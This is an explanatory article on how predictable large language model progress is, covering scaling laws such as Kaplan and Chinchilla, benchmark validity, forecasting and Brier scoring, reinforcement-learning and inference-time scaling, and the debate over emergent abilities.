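# How Predictable Is Progress in Large Language Models? Scaling Laws, Expert Timelines and the Record So Far

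## What does it mean to predict an AI capability?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and most coding assistants, and they have improved quickly since about 2020. People try to predict further improvements in two ways. Some researchers fit formulas that relate a model's results to the resources that went into it. Others ask AI researchers and experienced forecasters when machines will manage a particular task, and later compare the answers with what happened. Both methods produce lines on a chart, and these lines are easy to mistake for one another.

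### Training, compute and loss

Developers begin with a very large body of text, now often trillions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). During the main phase of training, called pretraining, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next would get a slightly higher probability another time.

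The loss is the model's average error in this guessing game. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one quarter gives 1.39, and one gives zero. An average loss of 1.39 therefore means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. Researchers measure the loss on text kept out of the training set.

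Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run. It is a count, so it does not depend on how fast the chips are. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the usual approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

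Pretraining alone gives a model that continues text. Developers then post-train it by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding responses that people prefer, and rewarding solutions that a program can check, such as code that runs. This can greatly raise a model's score on a maths test without any change in pretraining compute.

### What a benchmark measures

Most users want to know whether a model can fix a bug or solve a problem, not what its loss is. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and split each into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known maths benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer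 exactly matches the official one.

People plot a metric but usually draw conclusions about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. How well the metric supports those conclusions is a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Small design choices also matter. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark built from a calculator-free exam contains only numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score on it is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic with awkward numbers.

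The scoring rule can move a result just as much. Under pass@10, a model gets credit for a problem if any of ten attempts succeeds, so its score may be far above what it gets with a single try. Contamination can also raise scores, because test questions get into the training data and the model partly memorizes the answers. Whether a prediction such as "AI will reach 90% on benchmark X" comes true depends on all of these factors.

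### Two curve shapes

Loss tends to follow a power law in compute, meaning that each multiplication of compute by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. Benchmark scores cannot behave like that for long, because they have a floor and a ceiling. They tend to follow an S-shaped logistic curve. Invented but plausible numbers show the difference:

| Training compute | Loss (power law) | Benchmark score (logistic) |
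|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4.00 | 2% |
| 10× | 3.60 | 12% |
| 100× | 3.24 | 50% |
| 1,000× | 2.92 | 88% |
| 10,000× | 2.62 | 98% |

In the loss column every tenfold increase in compute takes off 10%. On a chart with logarithmic axes on both sides, these points form a straight line. The returns diminish severely: a doubling of compute lowers the loss by about 3%, and halving the loss would take nearly four million times the compute. (Text is never perfectly predictable, so fitted formulas often add a minimum below which loss cannot fall.)

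The score column moves by 10 points, then 38, then 38, then 10, although the steps in compute are equal. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the same shape to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C_m - D_b)}}$$

In this formula, C_m is the model's capability (C no longer stands for compute), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steep the curve is. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The research group Epoch AI uses this method in its Capabilities Index, a running measure that combines many benchmarks, and notes that it is hard to tell models apart when their scores are near 0% or 100%. Near 100%, this problem is called saturation, and it is why researchers keep having to build harder tests.

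The low end of a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, which is awkward for forecasters. With α set to 1, raising capability from six units below the difficulty to five below multiplies the score by 2.71, and going from four below to three below multiplies it by 2.64. An exponential would multiply it by 2.72 each time. Real measurements are much too noisy to reveal the difference.

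Researchers already disagree about this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks models' time horizons and reads the trend as exponential. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and concluded that the point of fastest growth had already passed. Progress since then gives that conclusion little support. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still showed the frontier of the Capabilities Index rising in a straight line, at 14 points a year. But someone who sees only the early part of a curve needs reasons from outside the data to expect a ceiling or not to expect one.

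### Three relationships that look alike

"AI improves predictably with scale" can mean at least three things.

**Loss against compute.** This is the cleanest relationship, because researchers can hold the training recipe fixed and vary only model size and the amount of data. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as smooth enough for a developer to estimate the benefit of a larger run before paying for it. The relationship does not establish what a given loss means for practical ability.

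Plotting **task score against compute** gives a wide scatter across models with different training recipes. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. Models with similar pretraining compute got very different scores, and among models without post-training, a larger one sometimes did worse than a smaller one. They therefore estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at each amount of compute, rather than the average. That score followed an S-curve as compute increased. At 10²⁴ operations, it was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition maths.

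They also drew the edge from one period's models and checked it against the next period's. It held on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of newer models below it was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In maths the edge kept rising, as later models scored higher with the same pretraining compute. So even when a chart plots performance against compute, the relationship it shows can depend on when the models were released.

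**Task score against calendar date.** News coverage mostly shows this relationship, and it is the least like a law. Scores change over time only because of changes in how much developers spend, how good their methods are, and which tests people use.

Predicting an AI capability starts with predicting spending. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better chips account for some of that growth, but training costs have also risen 3.5-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply costs by more than 500. Forecasters can't tell whether investors will pay that much by fitting a curve to past scores.

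Methods improve at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues model capability as a constant k times the natural logarithm of training compute, plus a term for the quality of the methods. Their central estimates are k = 0.168 and an improvement in methods worth 0.297 units a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, it contributes 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units. Together that is about 0.57, close to the 0.55 units a year that they measured at the frontier. (The match is no great surprise, since the methods term is simply what compute leaves unexplained.)

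Suppose compute growth slows to a factor of 2.2 a year, which is half the old rate in logarithmic terms. If methods keep improving regardless of compute, the trend slows to about 0.43 units a year. If methods improve only because labs run experiments on ever more compute, it slows to 0.28. We can't tell from the historical chart which is right, because compute grew steadily throughout.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the more pessimistic assumption and derive that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they find that models reach month-long tasks, at 50% reliability, in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend line is extended. Their model rules out AI systems speeding up research on methods without more compute, a limitation they acknowledge. As a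 check, they looked within two families of models, each with a fixed recipe, and found that the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, with some levelling off at the top. This is the right kind of evidence for a law in compute, but it comes from only two families.

The effects of compute and better methods are generally hard to separate because both grew together. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, and that growth in compute contributed more than better methods did. The 2025 benchmark analysis estimated a saving of about sixfold a year, with a range across three model families from no saving to fiftyfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*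 (2025) questions whether efficiency gains should be measured per year at all. It attributes 88% of the gains that it extrapolates for 2017 to 2023 to two changes, a new network design and a better balance between model size and data. Both bring larger gains at larger scale. If this is right, much of the apparently steady progress in methods is due to growth in compute.

The shape of a trend can depend on the measure. When Epoch AI launched its index, it found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, a gain of 14 points a year means that the time horizon grows about sevenfold a year. The same models then follow a straight line on one chart and an exponential on the other, and neither chart is the true picture. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection, arguing that no existing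 scale of capability has units of equal size the way degrees Celsius do. A claim that progress is exponential is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

Trends over calendar time also change when methods change. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated later progress.

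### What a forecast consists of

A usable forecast names an event and gives either a probability or a date for it, as in "There is a 70% chance that some AI system scores at least 90% on benchmark X by 31 December 2027." The claim "AI will soon be good at maths" is not a usable forecast, because no result could show whether it was right.

A forecast date summarizes a set of probabilities. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance that machines can do a certain job by 2028, 50% by 2033 and 90% by 2060. The median forecast is 2033, and the central 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2060. If machines can do the job in 2027, that is earlier than the researcher expected, but it hardly refutes a forecast that gave nearly a 10% chance of it happening by then. Reports that quote only the median leave out the other probabilities.

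A group's forecasts also have a median. If five people answer 2028, 2030, 2033, 2045 and 2080, the median is 2033 and the average is 2043. If the last answer were 2200 instead, the average would jump to 2067 but the median would still be 2033, which is why surveys tend to report the median. The spread of answers across a group is different from each person's own uncertainty, since five experts can all answer 2033 while each is deeply unsure.

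A prediction also needs a resolution rule, which is the rule for deciding what happened. It has to specify who runs the test, whether the model may search the web, how many attempts it gets, and whether the date that counts is the day of the result or the day of publication. The questions people most want answered are broad ones, such as when machines will outperform people at every task, and these are much harder to resolve than questions about a score on a named benchmark.

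### Scoring and calibration

The most common score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose Ana gave a 20% chance that a model would pass some threshold by the end of 2026, Ben gave 70%, and a model passed. Ana scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and Ben scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If no model had passed, Ana would have scored 0.04 and Ben 0.49. A person who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so an average above 0.25 is worse than answering 50% every time.

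Because the error is squared, Ben gets his lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating the probability he believes. If he believes 70%, his expected score is 0.21 if he says 70%, 0.25 if he says 50% and 0.30 if he says 100%.

The outcome of one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Many questions are needed to check calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance will happen. If 40% of the events that a group rated at 10% consistently happen, the group is badly calibrated and its probabilities are too low.

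However, calibration alone does not make a good forecaster. Imagine 100 questions, of which 50 turn out yes. One forecaster says 50% every time. Another says 80% on 50 of them, of which 40 turn out yes, and 20% on the other 50, of which 10 do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score, 0.16 compared with 0.25, because the second could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

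AI performance on maths, programming and science benchmarks often depends on the same few causes, so one unforeseen change in training methods can make a forecaster wrong in the same direction on twenty questions. These errors are closer to one large mistake than to twenty independent ones, but an average score does not show this.

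## Do training results follow a law in compute and data?

Pretraining results largely follow such a law. Simple formulas estimate a model's final loss well from its size and the amount of text it trains on, and developers have used them to forecast the results of runs thousands of times larger than those used to fit the formulas. Researchers also have formulas for the newer uses of compute, reinforcement learning and long reasoning when answering, but have tested them only on much smaller extrapolations.

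### The first formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large family of transformers, the network design behind almost all current language models. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, and the training sets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When a model had plenty of data and trained for long enough, its loss depended on the number of parameters N like this:

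$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.076, or 0.95. Formulas of the same kind relate loss to the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and to compute, with an exponent of 0.050 when the model is the best size for the compute budget. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. The compute formula held over eight orders of magnitude.

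The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size. This is a large part of why the result was useful, since a formula that changed with every design decision would predict very little.

Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a fixed amount can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into model size, with N growing as compute to the power 0.73 and data as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the model would be more than five times larger but train on less than twice the data. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that this seems at odds with the exponents for loss, since a given percentage increase in data lowers the loss more than the same increase in size. But those exponents apply when only one factor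 limits the model. The advice came from a separate formula for the loss a model reaches in a limited number of training steps, and it favoured stopping large models well before they had finished improving.

Developers followed it. DeepMind's Gopher was much larger than GPT-3, with 280 billion parameters, but trained on the same 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla and the balance of size and data

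Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) gave different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods, they fixed a compute budget and trained models of many sizes within it, giving the smaller ones more text. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, which was the best size for that budget. They repeated this for nine budgets and found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.51, so the two should grow at about the same rate.

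Their third method fitted one formula to all the runs:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the minimum, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They give the following losses for a model that grows tenfold in both size and data, and then does so again:

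| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.91 |

The first step multiplies compute by a hundred and lowers the loss by 17%. The model's uncertainty falls from that of a choice among 13 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among about 8. The second step multiplies compute by a hundred again but lowers the loss by only 10%. Each step roughly halves the gap between the loss and E (1.69), the lowest loss the formula allows.

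Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher. Their formula attributes 0.052 of Gopher's predicted loss to its limited size and 0.251 to its limited data. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.083 and 0.163, which lowers the predicted loss from 1.99 to 1.94. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

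### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the training schedule first. Training software changes a model's parameters in steps, and developers shrink the steps as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same schedule and the same number of tokens, then used losses from partway through those runs to estimate the results of shorter ones. The steps are still large at that point, so the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a short run with its own schedule. This made short runs look worse than they were, and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

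The 2020 models were also small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight bend in the relationship between compute and the lowest achievable loss, so projections from small models differ from projections from large ones.

The two groups also counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, because the formulas came out cleaner without it. The table is a minor part of a large model, but in a two-layer model of width 128, one of their smallest, it has about 6.4 million parameters and the rest of the network has 0.4 million. The relative gap between the two counts is therefore largest for the small models that Kaplan and colleagues relied on.

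Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the 2020 formula directly with their own at 10²¹ operations. The 2020 formula gave an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and theirs gave about 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that their guidance held up.

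### What the re-fit corrected

The advice has held up better than the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for the largest models, although Chinchilla used 20 and the other two methods supported that figure. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. Rounded, their constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

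These constants put the best ratio back at about 20 tokens per parameter. At the best ratio, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss as much as adding 1% more data. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the two gains are nearly equal under the new constants, but the gain from data is about a quarter larger under the old ones, which therefore imply using more text per parameter.

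Two mistakes explained the discrepancy. The fitting software had averaged errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made it stop before it reached the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The early stop also made the stated uncertainty too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs model size, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs.

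The error made little difference near the data. With the new constants, the loss for the tenfold step in the table above falls from 2.53 to 2.13, almost the same as before. The effect was much larger far from the data: for a model with 10 trillion parameters, the valley method gave a requirement of 292 trillion tokens of text, while the formula with the old constants gave 1,426 trillion.

### Predicting GPT-4

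A good fit to finished runs is weaker evidence than a forecast of a run that has not finished. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a forecast. The company trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4 and fitted

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the floor. The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any of its partial results, and reports that the final loss matched closely. The loss came from OpenAI's own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. (The company also predicted scores on part of a coding test, a harder problem.)

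A factor of 10,000 is a long way to extrapolate. But outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, because the report gives neither GPT-4's size nor its compute, and the chart shows compute only relative to GPT-4's. We also don't know how many similar forecasts failed at other companies.

Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, has since addressed part of this by publishing a forecast in advance. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team committed to a final loss of 2.252 before launching a run of 10²³ operations. The model was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token, here 16 billion out of 129 billion. It did better than forecast, finishing with a lower loss. For its Delphi models, Marin (2026) reports scaling laws that extrapolate 300 times beyond the fitted range. That result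 covers one recipe, trained mostly on English web text, with model size and data kept in the best balance.

Developers often depart from that balance on purpose, because Chinchilla's ratio minimizes loss for a given training budget and doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on much more than 20 tokens per parameter has a higher loss than the same training budget could achieve, but it is cheaper to run.

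### What a fitted law does not guarantee

**The fitted constants depend on the training recipe.** Kaplan and colleagues warned that the 8.8 × 10¹³ in their formula depends on how the software cuts text into tokens and has no fundamental meaning. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew slightly faster with compute on computer code than on web text, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which better data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. Changing the whole recipe can have a much larger effect. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that, after nine months of rebuilding its methods, it could match its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. That claim is about capabilities rather than loss, but a curve fitted to the old recipe would have predicted the new one's results poorly.

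**The formula can be wrong outside the range of runs used to fit it.** Chinchilla's formula puts model size and data in separate terms, so extra data has the same benefit for a small model as for a large one. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a formula in which size and data interact. On one large collection of runs, Chinchilla's formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss, yet its error far outside the fitted range was three times its error inside. With a sparser, L-shaped selection of runs to fit, its error far outside was six times that of the new formula. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) treats this as a case of the Rashomon effect, in which quite different statistical models fit the same data about equally well. Such models can still give very different predictions for a run a thousand times larger.

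**Text is finite.** If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has recently, and model size and data share the growth equally, the best dataset size grows about 2.2-fold a year, or more than 50-fold over five years. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, based on about 2,000 training runs, assumes that compute grows much faster than the supply of web text and studies how to train when data are fixed and compute is not. Chinchilla's formula is little help there, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it for training in which the model sees each piece of text about once. It has no term for the declining value of repeated text, although even Chinchilla's own run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

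**Theory only partly explains the pattern.** Hoffmann and colleagues based their three terms on a standard way of splitting prediction error. For simple two-layer networks, theory suggests an exponent of about 0.5 for size, and known limits on the training method suggest at most 0.5 for data. The fitted exponents were 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, and nobody derived them in advance. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why cross-entropy loss falls as a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, advises treating the word "law" with care, which seems right. Without an accepted explanation, there is no principled way to say where the pattern should stop.

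Some researchers have also argued that certain abilities appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. It used little compute until developers began to spend heavily on it with the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025. By one estimate, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialized chip running for an hour), less than 4% of what pretraining had used.

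That estimate appears in the largest public study of how this training scales, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practised maths problems. They held back 1,000 problems, and every 100 training steps they measured the share of attempts at these that succeeded. Since this share cannot exceed 100%, they fitted an S-curve:

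$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply it climbs. (A and B here are unrelated to the constants in Chinchilla's formula.) With B equal to 2, a run has made 80% of its gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

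In the main test, success rates measured up to 100,000 GPU-hours stayed close to the curve fitted to the run's first 50,000. The same approach worked for a larger mixture-of-experts model and for a run that combined maths with code. Repeating one training recipe three times moved the fitted ceiling by about 0.02.

The ceilings depended on the recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings, so a developer who chose between methods using short runs would sometimes pick the worse one. The larger model beat the smaller one's result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The curve therefore gives the ceiling only for one model trained with one recipe.

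This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for pretraining. The extrapolation covers a factor of two, compared with 10,000 for the prediction of GPT-4's loss, and the held-back test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Some runs with small batches (few problems per training step) kept improving on the test problems while their scores on outside benchmarks stalled.

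Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, examined both weaknesses. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. They then trained for another 150 steps, to nearly twice the compute, and tested the predictions on several kinds of benchmark. In the fitted range, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. Beyond it, the predictions were good in maths but less reliable in coding and planning. The model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code began to level off as the S-curve predicted.

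So twice the compute was not enough to settle whether a ceiling was near. Cheng and colleagues also show that, in a simplified model where training shifts probability towards reasoning strategies that work, both curves are good approximations over a limited range. This helps explain why each fits so well, but it also makes a good fit poor evidence of what happens beyond the fitted range.

Longer extrapolations exist outside language models. For *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents to play two video games. Average game scores did not extrapolate well. The researchers then gave the agents Elo ratings, as in chess, counting a win whenever one agent scored higher than another on the same version of a game. This rating rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the line predicted results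 at up to 100 times the compute used to fit it. In one game, though, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and over part of the range it shrank as compute increased. The researchers conclude that scaling laws need not exist for every environment.

### Compute spent while answering

A developer can also use more compute after training, each time a user asks a question. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, try several approaches, or produce many answers and pick one.

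The last of these has simple mathematics. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{n}$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63% and 1,000 give nearly 100%. If the chance per attempt is zero, more attempts won't help. The developer also needs a way to recognize the right answer, which is easy for code that a program can run but hard for most other work.

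Reinforcement learning can reduce the benefit of repeated attempts. Cheng and colleagues usually found that it raised success on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. It had made some rare but useful strategies rarer. On a planning task that the original model almost never solved, both measures improved, and the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

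Longer reasoning has given large and fairly regular gains. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* collects the available charts. They show OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, rising from about 20% to 80% on AIME, a hard maths competition, with 100 times the compute per answer. An Anthropic model, and several OpenAI models on a set of visual puzzles, improved at similar rates, though Ord notes that other combinations of model and test levelled off early. The effect of problem difficulty may also be regular. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that performance decays exponentially as problems get harder, and that the difficulty a model can handle before this decay begins grows as a power law in its number of parameters.

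The difficulty with longer reasoning is expense. A company pays for it on every question, but pays for training only once and can spread that cost over all its users.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks reinforcement learning scales worse still. In OpenAI's charts, using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised o1's score on AIME only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart of o1 and its successor o3 is roughly consistent with this: scores rose from 26% to 88% with 10,000 times the compute. One likely reason is that a model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

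These poor returns mattered little while reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, scaling it up tenfold adds 9% to the total. Once it uses as much as pretraining, scaling it up tenfold multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that matching the gain from one full GPT generation through reinforcement learning alone would take about a million times the compute. In November 2025 he expected perhaps another jump or two before the gains that need little extra compute ran out.

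Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning is often the more efficient way to spend compute, but disputes how much can be concluded from these charts. Ord read the slopes from a few points on axes with most of their numbers removed. Methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, which used much smaller scales than o1's, results improved more than twice as steeply with the best recipe as with a widely used earlier one.

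Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. By December, a newer one needed 5 million and cost about a third as much.

I find Epoch AI's objection to the 10,000-fold figure persuasive, because the figure rests on one company's early models. But Ord's point about the budget does not depend on the exact slope. Spending on reinforcement learning cannot keep growing much faster than total spending once it is a large share of the total. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose steadily up to November 2026, with no sign of the slowdown Ord expected, although the index does not distinguish gains due to reinforcement learning from those due to better pretraining or longer answers.

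## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Some abilities do appear suddenly, at least under scoring rules that give no credit for a partly correct answer. Many of the jumps reported in 2022 become gradual improvements under a finer measure. Others remain abrupt, and experiments on small models show that their abilities can change abruptly during training. Researchers still dispute how far these findings apply to the largest models, which cost too much to train repeatedly.

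### The 2022 claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a chart of score against training compute, the line stays flat at the level of random guessing and then rises steeply. Most of their cases used few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains a few solved examples before the question.

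GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until the 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations to improve on such problems. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Two researchers also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced test collection, by hand. They labelled 67 as emergent and 58 as smoothly improving. On another 45, including a Python programming challenge, no model beat guessing. A task's subject did not reliably indicate which group it belonged to.

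When scores stay at chance level as models grow, forecasters can't use them to predict when performance will improve. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on the Word in Context test, and its developers suspected the network design or the training objective. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times the compute. The size needed to beat chance also varies between model families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

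(Some complexity scientists object to the word itself. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reserves "emergence" for a reorganisation that allows a new and often simpler description of a system, which a jump on a chart does not establish.)

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer takes k steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is then

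$$p^{k}$$

For an answer with ten steps, this gives:

| Chance that each step is right | Average number of right steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The middle column rises by about one with each row. The last column barely moves at first, then goes from 11% to 90% in two rows.

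Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that solves 0.6% of such problems has a 55% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100. Large gaps between model sizes exaggerate it too. DeepMind's Gopher family went from 7 billion parameters to 280 billion with no model in between, and the larger model used 43 times the compute, so any improvement over that range appears as a single jump.

Multiple-choice tests have a different threshold. A model gets full credit if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and none otherwise. A model that raises the correct option's probability from 20% to 25% still gets no credit if another option has 26%.

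Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when they counted the corrections each answer needed instead of marking it right or wrong. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on the original right-or-wrong measure. On BIG-Bench, two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the cases labelled emergent. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those rules. The results for LaMDA are better evidence, because its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model gave to each option.

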